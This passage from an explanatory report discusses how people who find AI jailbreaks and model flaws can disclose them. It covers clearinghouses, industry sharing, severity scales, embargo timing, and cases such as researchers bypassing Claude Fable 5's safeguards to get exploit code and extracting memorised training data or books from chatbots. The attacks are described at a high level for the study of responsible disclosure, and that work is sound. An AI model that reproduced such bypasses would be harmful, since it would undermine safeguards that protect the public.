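Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse, a similar body with a wider role. It would accept reports year-round and grade them against one standard. It would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix. It could also host shared collections of jailbreaks for developers to train their filters on. After the embargo, it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers, and release figures on how often jailbreaks occur and how long developers take to fix each model.

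Those figures would be valuable because outsiders have no good way to compare developers' response times. But the clearinghouse would check the identity of everyone who submits a report. That is sensible for people handling weapons-related jailbreaks, though it would discourage finders who need anonymity. Money from developers could also put pressure on the clearinghouse when it grades their failures. A neutral board might reduce that pressure, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't discuss how the clearinghouse would be governed.

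#### The Frontier Model Forum

The large developers already have a private arrangement. By March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses (including jailbreaks), threats and dangerous capabilities, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement focuses on large risks to public safety and national security, such as biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. Before the agreement, the Forum had helped to notify researchers at other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

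The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing their models. The Forum also set up legal and technical measures to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. Without these, company lawyers would probably have blocked much of the sharing.

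Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks by February 2026, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. In May, the Forum wrote that sharing had led to concrete safety improvements, but it gave no examples and no count of the items shared. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask it to publish how much members use the channel. The Forum could do this without revealing any jailbreaks.

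An outside finder can't submit anything under the agreement, which covers only exchanges between members. It also leaves out some important developers. Five of the eight chat services in CERT/CC's 2025 note came from current members, but DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral's chatbot did not. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. Until then, a finder who has reported a serious jailbreak to a member can ask in writing whether that member will share the report through the Forum, and should contact non-members separately. A biased hiring tool or a made-up helpline number is probably outside the agreement's scope.

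#### The SAFE proposal

Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes another plan, which a group of more than 120 technology organisations announced on 4 August 2026. Under the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), organisations would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, and anyone affected would get prompt notice. No single vendor could control the conclusions. The plan might eventually help with behaviours that have no patch, because it calls for shared tests and defensive advice as well as fixes. But in August it was still a draft, with others invited to help write the rules, so finders could not yet use it to report anything.

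### Objections to sharing reports widely

#### A central store would attract attackers

A database of working jailbreaks for every major model would be worth stealing. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger, so FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. Finders can create and download a report without leaving a copy on the server or giving their identity, and they decide whether anyone else receives it.

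Not storing reports works well when a finder only downloads the report. It works less well once someone sends the report, because every recipient then has a copy. The paper's technical plans also include ways for recipients to retrieve past reports and export them in bulk, which seems to require someone to store them. Longpre and colleagues describe the no-storage design as the default, so it may be compatible with these features, but they don't explain where the reports would be kept. A finder with a very dangerous jailbreak should ask about this before sending the working prompts.

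Part of the clearinghouse's purpose is to host shared collections of jailbreaks, so it would become another target for attackers, alongside the developers who already store jailbreak reports. It would need security at least as good as theirs.

#### More recipients mean more leaks

A leak becomes more likely as more people receive a report. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of leaking it during the embargo, independently of the others. With 12 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is $1 - 0.98^{12}$, or about 22%.

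Telling only one developer is also risky. If that developer blocks the jailbreak and publishes an account of it, or if a journalist notices the change, the other developers learn of the problem at the same time as attackers. Longpre and Appel similarly warn that disclosing a flaw before it is fixed is more dangerous when the flaw is transferable.

It is better to limit what each recipient gets. If only seven of the 12 developers can block the jailbreak, those seven should receive the working prompts and the rest only a description. The chance that the prompts leak then falls to about 13%, and every developer that needs them still has them. FLARE-AI's plan to send less detail to incident databases follows the same principle. Letting finders set the level of detail for each recipient would also help.

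#### Recipients could get too many reports

A finder could send a report to another developer through FLARE-AI with one click, but the developer would still have to read it. Security researchers warned the FLARE-AI team that many reports with only small differences in wording could flood the system. The Frontier Model Forum likewise complains that careless sharing between companies leaves recipients with low-value information that lacks context or any indication of its importance.

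Suppose 100 people find versions of one jailbreak, and each sends a report to 12 developers. The developers then have 1,200 reports to read between them. If all 100 reports go to one coordinator instead, which recognises the duplicates and sends each developer one clear notice, there are 112 documents to read, and the coordinator reads 100 of them.

The security researchers suggested software that recognises reports with similar meaning, not just identical text. But this requires keeping earlier reports, or at least a summary of each, to compare with new ones. FLARE-AI stores nothing, which protects it against theft but means it can't easily make these comparisons, so recipients have to deal with duplicates. For now, CERT/CC is probably the best place to combine them because it already keeps case records and receives some FLARE-AI reports, though it has limited staff.

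Even without a coordinator, standard fields let a developer's software group reports by model and type before anyone reads them. A finder can also help by sending one report on the general trick, with several examples, instead of a separate report for each wording.

#### Rivals have little reason to help

A developer that passes on a jailbreak gives a competitor free safety work and may draw attention to its own failure. Longpre and colleagues suspect that reports stay with the first recipient because of competition, and nothing in the survey contradicts them.

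The Forum shows that rivals will share information under some conditions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that in spring 2026 the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts to train competing models on their models' answers. OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Copying threatened all three companies' profits, so each had a reason to take part. A jailbreak that works on several chatbots may give their developers a similar reason if an attack using one chatbot would bring tighter rules for all. A biased answer is less likely to give them a shared reason to act.

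Sharing can also bring legal obligations. The Forum warns that companies will share less if telling other members about a problem means they must also formally report it to a regulator. The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in keeping sharing separate from formal reporting. But the warning is plausible, because company lawyers tend to be cautious about any exchange that creates a new duty.

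These incentives don't matter if the finder or a coordinator tells every developer directly. That is the strongest argument for FLARE-AI and the proposed centres, since they would not depend on one company's willingness to help another. Each developer would still have to be willing to read unsolicited reports.

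## Who decides whether a behaviour is a flaw, and how serious it is?

When a developer receives a report about a model's behaviour, someone there decides whether the behaviour is a flaw and how serious it is. Those decisions largely determine when, if ever, an engineer works on it. In ordinary software, the finder and the vendor can argue from a shared measure, the CVSS severity score. The vendor may think a score is too high, but the finder can check it against the formula.

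Developers have no agreed equivalent for model behaviour. Each grades reports by its own rules, which it often keeps private, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that one developer's top-severity finding "might barely raise an eyebrow" at another. Published approaches also differ. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports Microsoft's view that an incident's severity depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not on the jailbreak technique alone. Anthropic has drafted a scale that grades the technique before anyone has used it to cause harm. A jailbreak that nobody has yet misused could therefore be rated minor under Microsoft's approach and critical under Anthropic's.

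### A panel to judge flaws against the model card

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which would stop developers from making the final decision. They define a flaw by reference to a model's stated intent and scope, so a finder first needs a clear statement of both. The developer would provide this in an extended model card covering the whole system, including its filters.

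The intent part of the card would contain a mission statement and, where possible, measurable promises. In one of the paper's examples, the maker of a malware detector promises a false-positive rate of 0.001 for each large customer. A customer who runs 10,000 harmless files through it should expect about 10 false alarms, so 100 would be grounds for a report. The scope part would list the system's limits and the known problems that the card excludes.

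A finder would submit a set of inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an argument that those outputs violate the card. The developer would check that the examples support the claim and then compare the behaviour with the card. It could reject the report because the examples don't show the problem, because the card excludes or permits the behaviour, or because the sample is unrepresentative. The finder could appeal any rejection to a panel of independent experts.

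Suppose a developer promises in its chatbot's card that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers about medicines will contain a dangerous dose. A finder submits 50 conversations, 20 of which contain one. The developer replies that the finder asked in an unusual, roundabout way, and that its own logs contain only 3 such answers in 10,000. Both figures may be right. The panel could inspect the logs without showing them to the finder, but it would still have to decide whether the promise covers only ordinary questions or any question a user might ask.

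Some disputes would be harder than that. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a moderation system that should be politically neutral but also has to enforce rules that one political group breaks far more often. No card can settle in advance which aim comes first, so the panel would be making a political judgement as well as a technical one. Cattell and colleagues expect few cases to reach the panel, because finders and developers settle most software disputes between themselves. They also want the panel to make sure developers carry out its decisions, but don't explain how it could.

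The proposal includes a "common use" clause to stop developers from avoiding reports by writing a narrow card. The clause brings a use into scope once enough people have adopted it, even if the developer never intended it. The paper does not set the threshold. Questions about medicines would probably pass any reasonable threshold, but very few people ask for help with a weapon, so the clause would not bring that into scope. A finder with a weapons jailbreak would have to rely on the developer's commitments in the card about refusing such requests.

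Cattell and colleagues planned to try the process in 2024 at Generative Red Team 2, an event at the hacker conference DEF CON 32. Participants would receive a detailed model card and write reports with enough trials to support a statistical claim. Developers would respond, and independent experts would hear disputes. In a note for the event, AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, Cattell says that the paper doesn't discuss the drawbacks of the process mostly because it was untested, and that the event would test "some of this". Developers that join such an event have already agreed to answer reports, so even a smooth trial would be weak evidence that the process works with developers that don't want to answer them.

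### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one finding was, and the model concerned went offline for almost three weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to a source close to Anthropic, the company had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

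Axios, citing unnamed sources, reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, telephoned administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to tell them about a report in which Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Anthropic says the researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

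On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. A letter followed at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, and it barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model, according to Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

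#### What the government and Amazon have said

Neither the government nor Amazon has given a detailed public account. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared. A US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department issued it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern".

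The fullest version of the government's case comes from an unnamed source familiar with its thinking, who told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Amazon's spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the calls, saying only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

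Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions software defenders normally ask. Her opinion is respected in this field, but Anthropic chose whom to show the report to.

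#### Anthropic's tests and the new filter

Anthropic reviewed the finding with the government and Amazon over the next two weeks and tested it on other models. It says that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the openly released Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only the safety margin, where its filters block requests that are probably harmless.

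If those results are right, they are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers very little. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, which seems to be what the government's source meant by "isolated". Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the capabilities unique to Mythos, but outsiders have little to check this against. The news site Techzine agreed in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* that the jailbreak was "minor" at most, but admitted that it knew very little about the details.

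The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter that, Anthropic says, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The figure covers only that technique, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it is based on. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. By Anthropic's summary, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

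When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic's system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Someone who repeated Amazon's test might therefore get much the same answer from the weaker model, unless that model's own safeguards prevented it. The filter probably gives little protection against this particular finding, and its main benefit may have been to help end the suspension.

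#### Was it a flaw?

Anthropic published its detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber filters should stop only after the model returned. It puts finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find in a low-risk category, much of which it means to allow, and exploit development in a high-risk category that it expects to block. A panel that applied this list literally might have dismissed most of Amazon's report but upheld the part about the exploit, even though eight other models could have written the same code. The June dispute mixed together two separate questions, whether a behaviour breaches the developer's stated limits and whether it gives an attacker anything useful.

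Another dispute about Fable 5 began the same week. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed a prompt-based jailbreak shortly after the launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic says the government's order resulted from Amazon's report, not this claim. On 30 June, it said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

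### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores.

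| Criterion | Question | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | No further than existing tools | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work for? | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns it into a real attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Almost none |
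| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is public, or very easy to find |

A technique that a tester could find with ordinary effort falls between the two ends of the last row, according to SecurityBrief UK.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score gives a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous enough by itself, because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other open findings, or because no remedy is likely soon.

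Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month would have scored high, because it would have given attackers something valuable that, Anthropic assumes, no other tool could. A jailbreak that got a model to do the same today would be CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell.

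Amazon's finding would probably rate at or near CJS-0 by the same reasoning, since Anthropic reports that weaker models could match it. Anthropic had just lost three weeks of sales over that case, and it then drafted a scale on which the case looks trivial. The principle is still sensible, because a jailbreak that yields only what a free tool already provides doesn't justify an emergency response. But the history helps explain Techzine's complaint that Anthropic is trying to write a rulebook for the whole industry.

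#### When several developers share the weakness

Judging a jailbreak by what it adds to existing tools is difficult when it works on several developers' models. If one technique works on three equally capable models, each developer could say that it adds nothing because attackers can already get the same help from the other two. All three could then leave the weakness open. Anthropic's draft counts weaker AI models as existing tools, but it doesn't say whether a rival's model counts if it must also be jailbroken. It should not count, because otherwise the most widespread jailbreaks could get the lowest severity grades.

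0DIN, which runs a bounty for weaknesses in AI models, takes the opposite approach in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*. Its score rises with the share of vendors affected ($V$), the share of models affected ($M$), the share of test subjects the technique works on ($S$) and the average fidelity of the output ($F$):

$$10 \times (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3S + 0.3F).$$

In 0DIN's example, a technique scores 6.95 because it affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has a fidelity of 80%. It would score 5.05 if it affected only one vendor and one model. This formula suits transferable flaws better, but it has no term for what attackers could already do without the jailbreak. A finder who reports to several developers could usefully give evidence of both how widely the technique works and what it adds to what attackers can already do.

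#### When the technique is already public

On this scale, a public technique gets the full score for discoverability, so publicity makes a jailbreak more serious. That is better for finders than Anthropic's security policy, which excludes widely publicised weaknesses that have no patch. Reviewers may also raise the level if there is no near-term remedy, so a known but unfixed weakness can receive a high grade.

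The severity rating depends on whether it is the technique or the information it produces that is public. An old, famous trick would score high on two of the four criteria if it gets expert-level help with a new attack. A brand-new trick that produces only what any scanner can find would be rated CJS-0.

The treatment of secrecy is less convincing. A jailbreak can get zero for discoverability because a trusted finder has kept it confidential, even if other people could assemble it from public techniques. A finder who cooperates may also get a lower grade than one who publishes. This makes some sense for deciding what to block first, since attackers can certainly use a published jailbreak, but a cooperative finder may reasonably feel that the grade is too low for the report.

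Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It makes no comparable promise for lower severity levels, where most reports will fall. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

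The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that it helped write the Forum's version.

The four criteria have slightly different names (capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery), and each is scored from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The four scores combine into a rating from low to critical, but the capability gain score limits how high or low that rating can be. A public technique again scores 3 for ease of discovery.

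The Forum is clearer than Anthropic about what a score of zero means. A jailbreak that gets a model to help flood a website with traffic scores zero for capability gain unless the model makes the attack better than the services criminals already sell. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum stresses that such a jailbreak may still do harm, and that developers should handle it under their usual policies and standard security ratings. That makes it harder for a developer to close a report just because it scored zero.

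A common scale would let a finder compare how two developers graded the same report, but the Forum advises against relying on its framework until it finishes taking comments on 21 December 2026. Kumari says the Forum will also test the framework against different jailbreaks. Like Anthropic's draft, the framework covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A finder who reports a chatbot for recommending dangerous doses, or a hiring tool for marking down one group of applicants, still has no shared scale to cite.

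### Should developers grade reports about their own models?

Even a good severity scale doesn't settle who should do the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to score flaws low, because they like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing, and a confirmed universal jailbreak undermines that claim. The incentive is real, but the evidence that developers act on it is weaker, and comes mainly from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's own experience of developers disputing how serious a finding was. Measuring the bias would require a set of reports graded by both developers and independent experts, and nobody has published one.

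Developers can answer that they alone hold much of the evidence. They can check their logs to see whether anyone else has used a technique, they know how many innocent requests a new filter would block, and they can run the model without its safeguards. The Forum's framework gives its top score for capability gain when a jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards, and a finder outside the company usually can't make that comparison.

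Cattell and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They think a developer should not have sole authority, "especially when they are the only entity that can verify the issue's existence", because then nobody else can check whether it rejected a report honestly. Their argument is stronger. A developer's private evidence is a reason to let it speak first and to protect its secrets, but it doesn't justify sole authority, because an independent reviewer can look at logs under a confidentiality agreement. Software security already has such reviewers. The bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd offer mediation or appeals, and organisations in the CVE programme can take disputes over identifiers to a higher body.

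Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a version that a developer could adopt without waiting for a new institution. The developer would publish a rubric detailed enough for a biologist or security expert to apply, and let finders appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overruled that expert, senior management would have to sign off, and the developer would include the case in published statistics. The developer would keep the final decision, but outsiders could see if it habitually graded flaws too low.

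Outsiders can already do part of the grading without help. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by Gleave's organisation FAR.AI, describes how researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic components and built software to recombine them. They ran several hundred thousand prompts against a selection of models and found no universal jailbreak in the two best-protected ones. A test like this shows how broad a weakness is and how easily someone could find it, but not how much an expert attacker would gain, the criterion that counts most on both draft scales.

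Independence alone does not make a judgement reliable, as the Fable 5 case shows. The government was independent of Anthropic, but it overruled the company within a day, in an order it did not publish. If an outside panel worked the same way, its judgements would be at least as hard for finders and developers to challenge as a developer's private rubric.

Until such a panel exists, a finder can make a low grade harder to defend. The simplest way is to send the same requests to an older or weaker model and include the results in the report. If that model can't give the same help, the developer has to explain why the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new. If it can, the finder can expect a low score for capability gain and concentrate on how many models and tasks the technique affects.

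## How long should a finder wait when no fix may come?

If a developer is working on a fix, the finder should usually wait for it, up to a date both sides know in advance. If no fix is coming, a few weeks is normally enough for the developer to block the reported example and warn businesses that use the model. After that, how much the finder publishes matters more than when, because strangers can misuse a working prompt far more easily than a general description.

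### What embargoes and deadlines are for

An embargo gives the developer time to fix a weakness before attackers learn about it. Without a deadline, the developer has little reason to use that time, because it faces few consequences for leaving a private report unread.

The best evidence for deadlines comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious weaknesses in widely used software, much of it made by other companies. For more than a decade before using deadlines, its researchers let vendors choose the publication date. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months, and vendors never fixed some weaknesses. Of the 2,131 weaknesses reported under a 90-day deadline by July 2025, vendors fixed 95.5% in time.

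Project Zero is judging its own policy here, and vendors were probably getting faster anyway. It also acknowledges that some vendors fix the bugs it reports before those reported by others, so a lone finder who sets the same deadline can't expect the same result.

Without a deadline, a report can stay private for years. ETV Bharat's *Chromium-Based Browsers At Risk As Google Accidentally Publishes Exploit Code* (2026) describes a flaw in Chromium, the software underneath Chrome and Edge, that someone reported to Google in late 2022. Google still hadn't released a patch in May 2026, when it accidentally published the details and working attack code on its bug tracker. By then, users had gone more than three years without a warning.

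### Software deadlines are getting shorter

Willis (2021) announced the 90+30 rule, which Project Zero followed until November 2026. A vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it did, Project Zero held back the technical details for 30 days after the patch while users installed it. In an example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a patch on day 47 led to publication on day 77. If day 90 came without a patch, Project Zero published that day, unless the vendor had promised a patch within the next 14 days. The deadline was seven days for weaknesses that attackers were already using.

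In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of early notice, publishing the vendor's name, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of each report, but nothing about the weakness itself (Willis, 2025). The notices were meant for companies that build the vendor's code into their own products. These companies were often slow to adopt existing fixes. A business that runs a chatbot on somebody else's model is in much the same position.

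Project Zero then dropped the extra 30 days. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team now publishes the details 90 days after the report, whether or not a fix exists. The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

The team's reasons all concern language models, which make it more likely that several people will find the same weakness during an embargo. They also help attackers work out an exploit from a patch almost immediately, so withholding the details after a patch protects few people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that the team told vendors it now finds several weaknesses a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and that it no longer has time to negotiate each disclosure date.

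Vendors objected that a sudden change would expose unfixed weaknesses, push them to fix the weaknesses Project Zero reported before more serious ones, and lead some vendors to stop trying. The staged schedule addresses the first objection more than the others. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects software maintainers to eventually burn out and give up.

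Only some of this applies to model behaviour. The extra 30 days are unnecessary for a hosted model, because the developer installs the fix itself. No period would be long enough for weights that people have already downloaded. The argument about rediscovery does apply, since anyone with an account can look for jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's deadlines for other people's software

Anthropic uses its Claude models to find weaknesses in other people's software, mostly open-source projects. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives maintainers 30 days to fix critical and high-severity weaknesses and 45 days to fix the rest. Earlier reports keep a 90-day deadline. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If nobody answers within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator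 and to publish when the deadline passes.

In practice, the deadlines have been applied less strictly. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 weaknesses in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. Many of the reports were recent, so the other 88% weren't necessarily overdue. But The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* describes maintainers asking Anthropic to slow down, and in June the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without publication. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on overdue serious weaknesses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. That was probably right, since setting a deadline doesn't give projects the staff they need to meet it.

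Anthropic does not generally apply this policy to reports that outsiders send about its own products. Its terms for jailbreaks leave the timing to an agreement with the finder and set no deadline, even for a serious jailbreak. A volunteer who maintains a free software library gets 30 days under the policy to deal with a serious weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the confidentiality terms of Anthropic's bounty can keep a jailbreak private even after Anthropic has fixed it.

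Anthropic's deadline for maintainers only determines when Anthropic publishes, and it applies even if the repair turns out to be hard. The same kind of deadline could therefore apply to jailbreaks, even if Anthropic objects that nobody can remove a whole class of them the way a maintainer can remove a coding error. When a pattern affects many projects at once, the policy says Anthropic aims to inform and support every maintainer before publication, which would also suit a transferable jailbreak well. A finder who reports one to Anthropic could reasonably propose the same 30 days, with a possible 14-day extension, and link to the policy.

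OpenAI treats the reports it receives and the reports it makes more alike. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) keeps findings about other people's software private, and OpenAI usually publishes them only with the vendor's consent. This is consistent, but it lets vendors delay a fix, which is the problem Project Zero's deadline was designed to correct.

Google asks outsiders only for reasonable advance notice before they publish. Google's *Expanding Transparency* also promises that, 30 days after a fix, Google will automatically publish reports that arrived on or after 1 December 2026 and earned at least $10,000. This won't help with most known but unfixed behaviours, because Google's bounties exclude jailbreaks and the 30 days start only when there is a fix.

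### How likely is somebody else to find it?

Suppose that other people find one particular jailbreak at a constant rate of 1% a day. The rate is invented, but it shows how quickly a small daily risk adds up. The chance that at least one other person has found the jailbreak after $t$ days is

$$1-e^{-0.01t}.$$

By day 90 this is $1-e^{-0.9}$, or about 59%. The table gives the same chance for other rates and waiting times.

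| Rate of rediscovery | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a day | 1% | 3% | 9% | 31% |
| 1% a day | 7% | 26% | 59% | 97% |
| 5% a day | 30% | 78% | 99% | Over 99% |

If the developer can fix the jailbreak in 30 days, waiting is clearly right. If the chance of someone else finding the method is 1% a day, there is a 74% chance that the fix arrives first. Publishing on day 0 would give everyone the method for the whole month.

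If no fix will ever come, the finder's silence keeps the behaviour secret only until somebody else finds it. If the chance of that is 1% a day, the secret lasts 100 days on average if the finder never publishes, and about 59 days if the finder publishes after 90. Permanent silence would therefore add only about 41 days of secrecy on average, and the finder would never have warned anyone.

That calculation counts every rediscovery as the end of the secret, which is too pessimistic if most people who find the jailbreak would report it or keep quiet. If only one in ten would post or misuse it, the relevant rate is 0.1% a day, and staying silent protects people for much longer. A finder can rarely know this proportion, but it may be fairly high for chatbot jailbreaks because many people who find them post them on X.

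#### When the developer can block only one example

A developer can often block the reported wording of a trick but not the trick itself. Suppose 20 wordings work, and other people discover each one at a rate of 1% a day. After the developer blocks the reported wording, 19 are left, and the chance that someone finds at least one within a week is $1-e^{-1.33}$, or about 74%. A long embargo on the trick therefore achieves little. The finder should still send the other 19 wordings to the developer and leave them out of the publication, since printing them would save attackers the work of finding them.

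#### When the class is already public

An embargo can't hide a class of weakness that people already know. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, goes further and considers any weakness reported with AI public by definition, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). That is too strong as a general rule, because two people with the same tool don't always look in the same place, but it is closer to the truth for a jailbreak assembled from published techniques. The finder of such a jailbreak can give the developer a week or two to add the new example to its filter, then publish the fact that the known class still works.

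### What happened in four earlier cases

The best-documented rediscovery is of a flaw in ChatGPT. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that the model then behind ChatGPT could output passages memorised from its training data, which may include personal information. They recovered more than ten thousand passages for about $200. They found the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August, and published in November after a 90-day wait.

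In early August, several other people independently found the same exploit, and at least one posted about it on Twitter, but they didn't realise that the strange output was training data. The embargo kept only that fact secret, because the trick was already public when OpenAI received the report. Users were also at risk during the 50 days between discovery and report, when OpenAI didn't yet have the researchers' account to work from.

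Several rediscoveries within a month suggest a rate well above 1% a day for that exploit. We can't infer a rate for jailbreaks in general from one case, and researchers are more likely to mention a rediscovery than the lack of one. Weaker but more recent evidence comes from Google, which now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports about its products as in 2023, though part of that increase must come from people sending more reports overall.

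The ChatGPT exploit is now history, but the class of vulnerability it belongs to still exists. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got four commercial models to reproduce parts of copyrighted books. In single runs with the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok didn't need a jailbreak, and the one the researchers used on Claude and GPT-4.1 was already public. Most of their other experiments recovered 10% of the book or less.

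The researchers told all four developers on 9 September 2025 and gave them 90 days. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat service, though this may have been an ordinary retirement rather than a response to the finding. The method still worked on some of the systems on 9 December, and the paper came out in January. Waiting longer would have hidden little, because this class of behaviour and the jailbreak were already public. The researchers also limited the harm by releasing full comparisons only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are out of copyright.

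An embargo worked better for a flaw that developers could fix. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues described how an outsider could recover part of a commercial model. Before publishing, they worked with the affected services to get mitigations in place and sent advance copies to every company that might be affected, including those where they couldn't confirm that the attack worked. Finlayson and colleagues found the same vulnerability at about the same time, so a much longer wait would have been risky. Most vendors whose policies mention such attacks now accept reports of them.

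In 2025, *Whisper Leak* described a method of eavesdropping on chatbot conversations, even though some of the affected providers had declined to fix the problem. Publishing it is easy to defend, because users who discuss sensitive subjects need to know about the problem before they can move to a provider that has fixed it.

### When the developer says it won't fix the behaviour

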